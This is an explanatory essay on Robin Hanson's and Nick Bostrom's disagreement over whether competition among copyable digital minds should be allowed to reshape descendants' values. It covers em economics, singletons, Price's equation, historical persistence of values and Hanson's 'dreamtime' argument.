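# Hanson and Bostrom on whether competition should be left to change our descendants' values

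## Who disagrees, and about which future

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. He has a doctorate in economics and a master's degree in physics, and has worked for NASA, Lockheed and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016). Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who wrote much of his work on the long-run future at the same institute.

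Hanson and Bostrom both expect that minds will run on computers, that people will be able to copy them, and that the copies will compete for resources. The minds that multiply or gain wealth fastest will make up a growing share of the population, and their values will spread with them. Eventually, the world's inhabitants may want things that hardly anyone wants today, though nobody decided that they should. Hanson and Bostrom disagree about whether to let this happen. Hanson expects the result to be tolerable, even good, and distrusts any power large enough to stop the process. Bostrom thinks the process could remove everything that makes the future worth having, and that in this case only global coordination could prevent the loss.

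In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future". His main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming peoples tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

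### Minds that people can copy

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as the original would. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes how researchers might make one. They would first learn which states the small units of a brain, such as synapses or clusters of cells, can be in, and how each unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the complete model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compared the job to moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. In 1994 he called the result an "upload", as Bostrom does, and the term "em" comes from his later writing.

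Hanson assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, because designing a mind from scratch might be harder than copying one. The order matters less than it seems, because the argument about population requires only a mind that someone can copy. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applied it to artificial intelligences as well.

A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs about 15 years to mature and then has to learn a trade. A new copy of an em can start work at once with all the skills of the original. Bostrom estimated that such a population could double in days or less. The remaining cost is the hardware, which a copy can borrow money to buy.

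Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who exists as an em. Somebody offers to pay for a second copy of her. She is indifferent to having company, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy would earn a lawyer's wage, and she agrees as long as that wage covers a minimum standard of living plus the repayments on the copy's computer and body. The same reasoning holds for each further copy, and the extra lawyers push the wage down until it reaches her minimum. Even if most ems refused such offers, a few willing ones could fill the whole profession, and the wage would settle near the lowest wage that any capable em lawyer would accept.

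The end point of this process is the subsistence level, the income at which a population can only just maintain itself. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued around 1800 that extra income would lead workers to raise more children until wages fell back. Income per head has instead risen for about two centuries, because total income has grown faster than population. Bostrom replied that this escape from Malthus's prediction depends on people wanting fewer children than they could support and on human bodies being slow to produce them. Free copying removes the biological limit at once. Selection gradually removes the limit set by people's preferences, since those who want many copies soon outnumber those who don't.

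Growth in Y cannot keep up forever either. Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, calculated that an income that doubled only once a century would rise in a million years by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, while the galaxy has some 10⁷⁰ atoms. Expanding into space would not remove the limit. Bostrom noted that settlers spreading in every direction at the speed of light would add resources at a rate of only about t², where t is time, while an unchecked population can grow exponentially.

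In his 1994 account, Hanson expected the most successful lineages of ems to be those that earned the highest long-term return on what they spent. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run, as would those too reluctant to copy. He did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because the winners might well spend on leisure where that raised their returns, though they would drop frills that added nothing to output. Total wealth would rise throughout, so ordinary people who owned a share of it could stop working and still grow richer.

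All of this depends on nobody limiting reproduction, as Hanson and Bostrom both say. A commenter on Hanson's 2009 essay thought this condition unlikely to hold, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it begins to cause trouble. The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees about wages. In remarks included in *Superintelligence 17*, a 2015 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he expects smart machines always to complement some human workers and so raise their pay. The guide's author replies that this must stop once a machine can do everything a person can, because nobody would then pay a person more than the machine costs to run. That seems right about what happens at that point, but it leaves open how soon machines will reach it.

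### One power or many

Whether anyone could restrict copying depends on how power is distributed. In a multipolar outcome, many independent powers compete and none can set the rules for all. The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government, a dominant machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces might qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

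Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, whereas *Superintelligence 17* calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

### The texts in order

Hanson's 1994 essay already argued that, with cheap copying and falling wages, selection would soon favour ems who value life even when it is hard or short. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) applied this reasoning to space colonization. In Hanson's model, colonists launch "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to others. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony at the front of the wave then leaves N/A successors. If that ratio were above 1, some colonists could trade part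 of their surplus for speed, by leaving earlier or flying farther, and become the new front. At a stable front the ratio must therefore be 1, with colonists moving as fast as they can without their numbers shrinking, and those who prefer to stay and enjoy their oasis fall behind.

The model needs colonists with varied or changeable values, the freedom to act on them, and enough time for selection to take effect. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, raises doubts about whether there would be enough time. It considers settlement by very long jumps, which involves few generations, and suggests that internal competition might then lead to different strategies.

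In "The Future of Human Evolution", circulated as a draft in May 2001 and published in 2004, Bostrom described how competition could eliminate what people value and argued for a singleton as the remedy. He wrote "What is a Singleton?" in 2005 and published it in 2006. In a 2008 essay on the frontier of space settlement, Hanson wrote that the conduct of our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In his 2009 dreamtime essay, he described the present as a brief age in which people can get by despite acting on false beliefs and maladaptive values, those that reduce the future spread of whoever holds them.

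Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the multipolar case. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom expects human wages to fall to about the price of machine substitutes, and income to go to the owners of capital. If newly created minds draw on a common pool of resources, he expects population to grow until resources limit it. Requiring parents to endow their offspring from their own wealth would avoid this. Hanson's *The Age of Em* followed in 2016. On the book's website, he writes that if one em is trained for a job and copied a million times, the world economy may double every few weeks. Hanson has quoted a reviewer who traced the whole book back to the 1994 essay.

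Between 2023 and 2026, Hanson wrote posts about artificial intelligence and what he calls cultural drift, in which cultures move away from adaptive norms when selection among cultures is too weak to correct them. Richard Hanania (2023), in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reported that Hanson predicted artificial life will eventually rule the planet and is unlikely to be very similar to us.

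### What they share

Hanson and Bostrom hardly differ on the mechanics of competition. Both forecast a return to Malthusian conditions if reproduction stays unrestricted, and both regard present human behaviour as out of evolutionary balance. Bostrom pointed out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and that most men do not. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that any conflict between people's values and maximal growth was a temporary aberration caused by recent rapid change. Both cite the Hutterites, a religious community in North America with about nine children per family, as an exception. A group like that will in time outnumber everyone else if it keeps its habits and its members.

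They also agree that only unified control could stop the process. Hanson (2003) wrote on a mailing list that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Bostrom makes nearly the same claim, that only a singleton could rein in evolution, and offers it as a reason to consider having one.

### Where they part

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how bad the unguided result would be. In 2009 Hanson wrote that descendants living near subsistence would be "basically happy". His 1994 essay contains something like a reason for this. An em who makes many poorer copies of herself prefers that to being one rich individual, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. Bostrom feared a world of enormous wealth with nobody conscious to benefit from it, or one whose conscious inhabitants do nothing but drudgery.

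Hanson and Bostrom disagree most clearly about a milder outcome that both considered. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied many times to get used to having rich but marginal descendants, whose share of wealth and population would shrink. Bostrom imagined that beings who still care about friendship, art and play might survive in undiminished numbers but become an ever smaller fraction of the population. He called that a disaster because their competitors would have consumed resources that could have served better purposes.

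Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they are considering different stages of the future. Hanson's 1994 forecast concerns ems whose minds are still recognisably human. He stopped at the point where people learn to merge copies or split off parts of minds, because he found it hard to see further. Bostrom's worst scenario begins roughly there, with a market in separate mental modules. One could consistently accept Hanson's account of the earlier period and Bostrom's of the later one. But they still disagree about the later period, because in 2009 Hanson applied his cheerful verdict to distant descendants who have redesigned both their minds and their bodies, though he gave no argument for it there. Bostrom wrote that there was no strong reason for or against treating his scenarios as the default, so he was not predicting the disaster.

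They also disagree about whether control would be better. Hanson argued in 1994 that without world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until some other country made them. Computers would also get cheaper during the delay, making the transition more sudden and more unequal. He preferred to accept uploads or, at worst, to tax them. Bostrom also proposed taxes, but to protect beings who enjoy life against more efficient rivals, and he thought that any power short of a singleton would fall behind its competitors if it levied them. He conceded that a singleton might turn into a permanent global tyranny. According to Assadi, Hanson later worried that a world government with no competitors would "rot".

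### How far they have answered each other

Little of this contrast comes from the two men arguing with each other, though they read each other's work early. Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments on the colonisation paper, and Bostrom thanked Hanson for comments on the evolution paper, in which he cited Hanson on the economics of uploads and on the race into space. In 2005 Bostrom used Hanson's colonisation model as a reason to favour a singleton, since the model predicts that settlers without one will burn up the resources of space in their hurry. He borrowed Hanson's premises but did not take up Hanson's opinion of how good the outcome would be.

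Hanson's 2009 essay names no opponent. Near the end, he imagines future tragedies about people of our era who foresee with horror the long, stable, adaptive ages to come and try in vain to prevent them. Hanson may have had Bostrom in mind, since the description fits him well enough, but this is a guess.

Hanson did criticise *Superintelligence*, but on another matter. He doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could, within weeks, turn a weak machine into one that outdoes everybody, and complained that Bostrom had hardly discussed the point. This doubt bears on how likely a singleton is, but not directly on what competition does to values.

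Other readers have mostly discussed Hanson and Bostrom together. *Superintelligence 17* announced that the week on Bostrom's multipolar chapter would be heavy on Hanson. Assadi lists both among the few writers who have considered evolutionary futures at length, and he reports that futurists are divided on how good such a future would be. To support this, he cites Hanson's book and the responses of Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander, but nothing by Bostrom. Hanson and Bostrom do not seem to have debated the fate of human values point by point, so the opposition between them comes largely from readers comparing texts written years apart.

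## What value drift is, and whether it always happens

Value drift is any change over time in what the members of a population, or their successors, ultimately care about. Biologists use "drift" only for change that comes from chance, but writers on the long-run future rarely do. They use it for at least four processes: random change, selection, changes of mind and deliberate redesign. The competition that Hanson and Bostrom describe is selection, so a remedy for one of the other processes may not affect it.

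### Four processes with one name

Random change is easiest to see in a small group. Suppose that 100 young people each pick one elder at random and adopt that elder's values, and that half of the elders care about keeping the sabbath. Luck alone will typically move the share of sabbath-keepers by about five percentage points in a generation, up or down. Among a million young people, the share will typically move by only 0.05 percentage points. Random change has no consistent direction and is weak in large populations, though over enough generations it can add up to a large change in a group's values.

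Selection is change that happens because some types multiply or gain resources faster than others. If sabbath-keepers raise more children than their neighbours, and the children stay in the faith, the share of sabbath-keepers rises even though nobody has changed their mind. A large population does not prevent this. The share keeps rising as long as the difference in family size lasts.

Values also change when people hear an argument, become richer, copy somebody they admire, or grow up with a slightly different idea of a custom than their parents meant to teach. A population's values can change in these ways even if no group grows faster than another.

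In deliberate redesign, someone chooses the new values and then installs them. Governments have tried to do this through schools. Redesign could be far more exact with minds that run on computers. Assadi imagines digital minds that become more committed to their work, or more afraid of doing it badly, because such minds do better in competition. Here redesign and selection work together. An engineer may choose each edit, but the market determines which edited minds people copy, so nobody chooses the overall result.

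Exact copying would not be enough to keep the values of a population of ems from changing. A new copy of an em starts with all of the original's values, so none are lost in teaching, as they can be when each human generation has to learn them afresh. But a lineage whose values lead it to make more copies will still outgrow the rest. Exact copying even makes this selection more effective, because the values selection favours in one generation pass intact to the next.

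The distinction also matters for consent. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument can say whether she is glad she did. Under selection there may be no such person, because those who held the old value may keep it until they die, while people with other values leave more successors. Whether it is a loss when descendants' values differ from ours is a separate question, but the answer could well depend on how the difference arose.

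### Splitting a change into its parts

George Price found an equation that separates selection from every other source of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from little more than definitions.

Let zᵢ measure some trait in person i. For a value that people either hold or do not hold, zᵢ can be 1 for a holder and 0 for anyone else, so that the average, z̄, is the share of holders. Let wᵢ be the number of successors that person i leaves. They may be children, pupils or copies. Let Δzᵢ be the difference between the average trait of those successors and the trait of person i. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is then

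Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors and E stands for an average over the first generation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with more of the trait tend to leave more successors and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The first term is the selection part. The second is the transmission part, which measures how far successors differ from the people they succeed, counting each person in proportion to the number of successors.

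A person with twice as many successors counts twice as much in the next generation's average, so the new average is E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. The expression in square brackets is, by definition, the covariance of w and z.

Suppose that 50 people in a population of 100 hold some value. Holders leave an average of 1.0 successors each, and the others leave 1.2. A tenth of the holders' successors abandon the value, and nobody else adopts it. The next generation has 110 people, of whom 50 are successors of holders and 60 are successors of the others. Five of the 50 abandon the value, so 45 people still hold it, and its share has fallen from 50 percent to about 41 percent.

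In the equation, half of the nine-point fall comes from selection and half from transmission. The average number of successors is 1.1. The average of w times z is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − (1.1 × 0.5), or −0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives a selection part of about −4.5 percentage points. For the transmission part, half of the population has w = 1.0 and Δz = −0.1, and the other half has Δz = 0. The average of w times Δz is therefore also −0.05, and dividing by 1.1 again gives about −4.5 points.

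If the same rates continued for ten generations, the share of holders would drop to about 4 percent. Selection alone would reduce it to about 14 percent, and abandonment alone to about 17 percent.

The two parts can also work in opposite directions, so a value can decline even when the people who hold it leave more successors. If holders instead leave 1.2 successors each and the others 1.0, selection raises the value's share by about 4.5 points. But a tenth of the holders' 60 successors abandon the value, which lowers the share by about 5.5 points, to about 49 percent.

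Gardner also writes the selection part as a product of two quantities: how steeply the number of successors changes with the trait, and how much the trait varies in the population. In the first example these are −0.2 and 0.25, which multiply to −0.05. If everyone holds the same value, the variation is zero, and selection has no effect until somebody's value differs.

Some biologists consider the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to be told this. The equation divides a change that has already happened into its parts, but it doesn't predict anything by itself. The ten-generation figures above also assume that the rates stay the same.

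The basic equation also doesn't separate selection from luck. If the sabbath-keepers in a small village have fewer children one year for reasons unrelated to the sabbath, the shortfall still appears in the covariance. Gardner solves this by defining wᵢ as the number of successors person i would have on average, across all the ways things might have turned out.

### What a trend reveals about its cause

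In genetics the transmission part is usually close to zero. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, so a lasting trend in a bodily trait is good evidence of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the same inference fails for culture because people don't copy ideas directly from one another. They interpret what they see or hear somebody do, and later do something of their own, usually for some purpose other than accurate copying. Their memory and purposes tend to push the result in a consistent direction.

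Nettle made the point with simulated songs. Each simulation had 1,000 singers and ran for 20 generations, and each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation. A song's complexity was how unpredictable it was, and simple songs were easier to learn. In the first simulation, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils, who learned accurately. In the second, pupils chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most pupils, but the pupils simplified so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, though selection caused the trend in the first simulation, played no part in the second and worked against it in the third.

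The trend in a society's values is therefore poor evidence of whether competition caused it. To judge that, one has to know who left successors and what those successors learned.

Researchers have measured part of this for some modern values. *Political Attitude and Fertility* uses the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, and finds that more conservative respondents have more children on average. Its statistical model adjusts for age, sex, education, income and religious attendance. If the model's coefficients are on the usual logarithmic scale, moderates have about 17 percent more children than otherwise similar people who call themselves extremely liberal. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* brings together comparable findings about gender roles. People with more egalitarian beliefs tend to have fewer children, or to intend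 to have fewer, and parents pass such beliefs on through both upbringing and genes. The age at which people have children may also matter, because the children of younger mothers join the adult population sooner.

Egalitarian views of gender have nevertheless become much more common in many countries over the past century. If people with these views have been having fewer children, others must have been adopting the views faster than selection removed them, as in Nettle's third simulation. This may not continue, because conversion slows as fewer people remain to convert, while a difference in family size can keep having an effect as long as children take after their parents. But neither study gives much reason to expect today's differences in fertility to stay the same for centuries.

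Telling chance from selection is harder still. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how the archaeologist Neiman tried to do it with decorated pottery from southern Illinois, made between about 200 BC and AD 600. He compared the variety of decorations with what a formula from genetics predicts if potters copy each other at random. A match points to random change, and a mismatch to selection. Archaeologists have called such random change "cultural drift", a term Hanson later used for a different idea, his worry about unguided value change.

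A match with random copying can mislead, however. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) studied how first names come into and go out of fashion. The overall frequencies of names look like the product of random copying. Yet the researchers concluded that names rise and fall almost entirely through regular forces, much as an infection spreads and dies out, and that outside events very rarely matter. A history of values could also look like aimless wandering and still have had regular causes.

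### The case that values always change

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that descendants have consistently changed their priorities, norms and values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and that they eventually became powerful enough to win most conflicts with living ancestors. People now live longer and culture changes faster, so a wider range of conflicting values coexists. Hanson expects all this to continue by default, and thinks ancestors would need unprecedented powers over their descendants to prevent it.

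Hanson's main evidence is two great transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He described them in blog posts from 2010 and 2017, which Arjun Panickssery has collected on a page called *Our Past*. In his account, foragers shared food and disliked anyone who bragged or gave orders. They settled disputes by talking until the band agreed, and were relaxed about sex. Farmers accepted hierarchy and slavery, valued property, honour and marital fidelity, and believed in powerful gods who punished rule-breakers. Hanson suggests that fear caused this change in values. Poor farmers lived close to ruin, so an angry god or angry neighbours were a credible threat to their lives.

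Industry then made people rich, and the fear weakened. Hanson argues that attitudes have since moved back towards those of foragers, with less cruelty, looser sexual rules and more respect for nature. The main exceptions are school and the workplace, where people put up with far more ranking and domination than foragers would have accepted, because industrial production requires it. He sees a similar change in ancient Rome. Around the fifth century BC, fathers had absolute authority over their families. By the first century BC, Romans were much wealthier, gave women more freedom and took an interest in the rights of children and animals.

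Changes in values over the last few centuries are easier to reconstruct. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, suggests that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, sexual freedom and equality between men and women. It adds that early Christians would probably regard many liberal forms of Christianity today as heretical.

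The evidence for the earlier transition, from foraging to farming, is much thinner. Hanson based his portraits of foragers and farmers on wide reading rather than measurements, and nobody recorded what the first farmers wanted, including whether they would rather have kept hunting. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* includes the same admission about Assadi's account of farming.

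Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper, also cites the spread of farming but draws a somewhat different lesson. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, he argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competitive pressure is strong or random drift is substantial. He says nobody decided on the states, slavery, epidemics and stricter divisions between men and women that followed farming, and nobody chose the modern world as a whole or even understood it as it arrived. He allows for exceptions such as the early Christians, whose influence was large and fairly lasting. But he doubts that people should describe the danger from new technology as a loss of control over the future, because he thinks humanity has never had much control over it.

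This supports Hanson's view that unchosen change is normal. It gives less support to the claim that values must always change, because Garfinkel does not think changing values were the main cause of what happened. He says new technology and economic conditions came first, and much of the change in values followed from them. In his view, the first farming societies did not become unequal because their members had grown fonder of inequality. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the difference between the average society of 10,000 BC and that of AD 1000 would have been less than half as large. When another participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stood still, he answered, "Certainly not arbitrarily far."

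People can also live very differently from their ancestors while their ultimate values stay much the same. A farmer who works longer hours than a forager may care just as much about rest and company but have less of both. The participant who questioned Garfinkel thought that the values of people 150,000 years ago, of people now and even of Hanson's imagined ems were not all that different on some absolute scale. Nobody has such a scale, which is a difficulty for both sides. Hanson can point to changes in nearly every norm, and a critic can reply that the norms all serve the same few wants, such as food, safety, status and love.

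Assadi's evolutionary future includes cases where competition changes what people value and cases where it leaves their values alone but determines which practices can survive. Only the first is value drift. In the interview he adds that his definition depends on what people would have chosen beforehand and whether they had a real chance to choose. Their approval afterwards is weak evidence of this, because societies tend to work better when their members like the way things are, so people in the future will probably find their world reasonable however it came about.

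### Values that have lasted

Some values and institutions have survived for a long time. Assadi mentions political constitutions and many features of the world religions, which have lasted although they do not seem to be what competition would favour most. He cites John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. Garfinkel grants in the same discussion that most people in Europe have been Christian, and most in the Middle East Muslim, for more than a thousand years. Another participant notes that vegetarianism has for centuries been far more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's.

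Economists have looked for this kind of persistence in historical records. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where inhabitants murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns that spared their Jewish communities. In the 1920s, nearly six centuries later, attacks on Jews were more likely in the towns where the medieval murders had taken place, and the Nazi Party won more votes there. The connection was weaker in towns with much long-distance trade or rapid growth, which suggests that contact with outsiders and the arrival of newcomers weaken such attitudes.

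In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the old idea that plough farming made gender roles less equal. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so it gave men an advantage in the fields and left women more often at home. The economists found that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough hold less equal views of gender today, and that fewer of the women do paid work. The same difference appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbours, so families have probably handed it down.

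A third example comes from Australia, where men greatly outnumbered women in many places in the nineteenth century. According to *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms*, the places that had the largest surplus of men now have more violence and suicide, more separation of men's and women's jobs, and more opposition to the rights of sexual minorities. After checking broader political attitudes, the researchers concluded that the result for the 2017 vote on same-sex marriage was specific to attitudes towards homosexuality, rather than a sign of general conservatism.

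These studies show less persistence than they appear to, because each of them compares places or groups. Suppose that 60 percent of one town and 40 percent of another hold some prejudice, and that a few centuries later the figures are 30 percent and 10 percent. A study of the two towns would find strong persistence because the gap is still 20 points, even though average prejudice has fallen from 50 percent to 20. Australia as a whole voted for same-sex marriage, which hardly anyone there would have contemplated in the 1850s. The persistence studies do not refute Hanson, since differences between places can last while values change greatly in all of them. But they do count against the view that each generation shapes its values afresh.

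### Rate, direction and necessity

Hanson's history is hard to read as values moving ever further from a starting point, because the second of its two transitions partly undoes the first. If people drop the farmers' rules once they can afford to, then the tastes he attributes to foragers survived some ten thousand years of farming well enough to return. He says that forager ways feel more natural to people, and that ten thousand years is too short for people to adapt fully to farming. His best example of change is therefore also an example of underlying tastes persisting. Two transitions are also very little evidence from which to extrapolate a direction.

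The speed of change is better established. Foragers' ways changed much more slowly than farmers' ways, which in turn changed slowly compared with those of the past two centuries. But the fast recent changes cannot owe much to selection, because, as Hanson observes, the industrial era has left no time for much genetic selection and only limited time for cultural selection. Assadi makes a similar argument that when technology changes quickly, an advantageous institutional practice has no time to spread everywhere before conditions change again. Most of the change that living people have witnessed has therefore probably come through learning and changed circumstances (the transmission part of Price's equation), so it is poor evidence about how quickly competition would remake values. Assadi expects selection to gain strength if technological progress eventually slows, because the same practices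 would then stay advantageous for long enough to take over.

Hanson's move from "always has" to "will by default" is reasonable as long as the conditions behind the pattern remain in place. In every recorded case, people grew old and died, their successors learned values from imperfect teaching, and no single state ruled the world, so there were always competitors. These cases do not show what would happen without death or without rivals. Assadi argues that technology could remove some of these conditions. Artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI able to do almost all human labour more cheaply or effectively than people, need not age. It could store a detailed record of values and use error correction to keep it intact, and its operators might be able to reset it to an earlier state if its goals began to change. Indefinite life extension would let leaders stay in office, so values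 would no longer change merely because one generation replaced another.

There are still strong reasons to doubt that anyone will fix values for good. *AGI and lock in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, discusses ageing and death, foreign intervention, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Small risks also add up. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of failing in each century has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. It would do better only if its risk of failing fell over time. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

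Assadi names three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that favours defence so heavily that communities can ignore their competitors. If preventing it requires at least one of these, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three failing to appear. Someone who gave each condition a 50 percent chance of appearing, given that the earlier ones had not, would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more. Assadi argues only that a person needs very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility, and he does not defend any particular figure.

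The essay on Reducing Suffering leaves open whether an advanced civilization will ever manage to preserve its goals, and adds that a good deal of change may happen first. The goals it made permanent could then be very different from those of anyone alive today.

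## Hanson's dreamtime and the claim that present values are maladaptive

Selection has had little time to adjust people's values to the conditions that industry created. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argued that this makes the present a strange and temporary age. He took the name from the dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian belief, whose events set a society's values, symbols and laws. He thinks our distant descendants will remember our era as a time of legend, when people acted on wild ideas and a few of their choices may have permanently changed history.

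Hanson argues that economic growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. If people are still free to have as many children as they like, population will catch up with income, and most descendants will live near subsistence. He expects their behaviour to be adaptive again, as he believes it was among foragers, who also lived near subsistence in a slowly changing world. Our era falls between those two long ages, so he concludes that it will stand out for false beliefs and maladaptive values that have large effects.

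### What the arithmetic shows

A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so an income that doubled every century would double 10,000 times. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, or roughly 10³, so 10,000 doublings multiply it by roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰. The galaxy has some 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to produce more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ times as much as the whole world economy produces today.

Growth would become hard to sustain long before the million years were up. After about 23,000 years, income would have grown 10⁷⁰-fold, and each atom would have to produce as much as today's entire economy.

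The calculation assumes some limit to the value that people can get from an atom. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), Wei Dai pointed out that Hanson had once written that he knew of no law that set one. Hanson replied that he could not rule out surprises in future physics, but that we can estimate the limit from present physics. The exact limit hardly matters, because even if an atom could produce a trillion times today's world income, growth at this rate would last only another 4,000 years.

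So total income cannot keep doubling, and income per head must stop rising too unless the population keeps shrinking. But income per head need not fall, because ten billion people who had only enough children to replace themselves could live indefinitely at whatever income they had reached.

The same arithmetic applies to population. If today's eight billion people doubled in number every century, they would outnumber the galaxy's atoms in about 20,000 years. Population growth must therefore stop. It could stop because people want few children, because somebody limits how many they have, or because they have run out of resources.

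Hanson uses selection to argue that resources will limit population growth, in a passage his colleague Bryan Caplan quoted on the economics blog Econlib (2009). He reasons that if enough people are free to choose how many children they have, a substantial fraction will eventually have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least once a century. If the economy doubles less often than that, income per head must fall until people cannot afford more children.

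A group can double in a century with only about 2.5 surviving children per couple, assuming generations of 30 years. Suppose 1 percent of a population is inclined to have families of this size and always passes on that inclination, while everyone else has just enough children to replace themselves. The fast-growing group would be a majority after seven centuries and more than 90 percent of the population after ten.

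Dai's essay lists several ways this could fail. A world government might limit births. Communities with strong defences might limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out, or states might find that machines add more to their power than extra people do. Ideas might also spread because they lead people to spend their resources on the ideas instead of on children. Hanson answered that he was giving his best estimate, without great confidence, and that it concerned median income, so a few well-defended countries could stay rich while most of the world's people were poor. Dai thought the average mattered more, since one person with half the world's income could preserve much of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence. Similarly, a small minority with a great deal of property could preserve values that selection works against.

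### Why people now behave maladaptively

Hanson gives several causes, and the simplest is wealth. A poor farmer who trusts a charm to protect his crops may lose the harvest and starve, while an office worker who buys an equally useless remedy loses a little money. Wealth lets people live long and happily while acting on beliefs that would once have ruined them.

One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that poor tribes have bizarre beliefs too, so wealth cannot be the reason for ours. Hanson had partly answered this in the essay, where he accepted that foragers had many illusions but thought these rarely made them much worse off, because the illusions were well adapted to the way foragers lived.

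The next cause is signalling, or behaving in ways that show one's qualities to others. Hanson thinks people often deceive themselves about why they do it. They think they pay for doctors to make a relative well, when they are largely showing that they care, and that they take part in politics to help the country, when they are showing loyalty. This self-deception worked well enough for foragers, but it can be harmful in a world that keeps changing.

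Hanson adds that people seem to signal more in good times. Few of our ancestors' possessions lasted long, so the best way to prepare for bad times was to gain allies and a reputation. By their standards, the modern era is one long stretch of good times, and people respond by signaling heavily through leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism.

Hanson also distinguishes the practical "near" mode of thinking people use for things close at hand from the abstract "far" mode they use for things distant in space or time. He believes the far mode evolved largely to make a good impression, so it tolerates errors that look attractive. Modern life requires much more abstract thought than foraging did, which gives those errors more influence.

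Finally, there are super-stimuli, artificial things that appeal to an evolved taste more strongly than anything in nature. Foragers listened to stories and music now and then, around a safe campfire. People today can have drugs, music and television at any hour, all made by highly skilled specialists. Hanson thinks people are also too easily persuaded by professional writers and storytellers, who tend to say what their audiences or patrons want to hear.

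These explanations are plausible, but Hanson offers no measurements to support them, and some of his examples are hard to classify. He says that people spend vast sums on medicine that does not make them healthier. That spending is a mistake if they want health, but it may achieve their aim if they want to show love. His clearest case is family size. People in rich countries could raise many more children than their ancestors could, but most choose to have only a few.

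### Happiness at subsistence

Hanson gave his reasons for calling these descendants "basically happy" in an earlier discussion, not in the essay. Readers commenting on Overcoming Bias quote him as writing that lives of continuous torture, in which people would rather be dead, were rare. A reply that appears to be his adds that today's poor would be better off rich, but that their lives are good on average and it would not be better if they had never existed. Caplan noted that, as far as he understood, Hanson cares about total welfare rather than welfare per head. On that view, a very large number of modest lives could be better than a small number of rich ones.

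One critic in the same discussion replied that thousands of people starve to death every day and hundreds of millions are malnourished, so anyone who imagines a future full of poverty has good reason to imagine suffering. Another thought Hanson should ask whether poor people would give up ever having existed if this made their brothers and sisters richer, not whether they would prefer to be dead.

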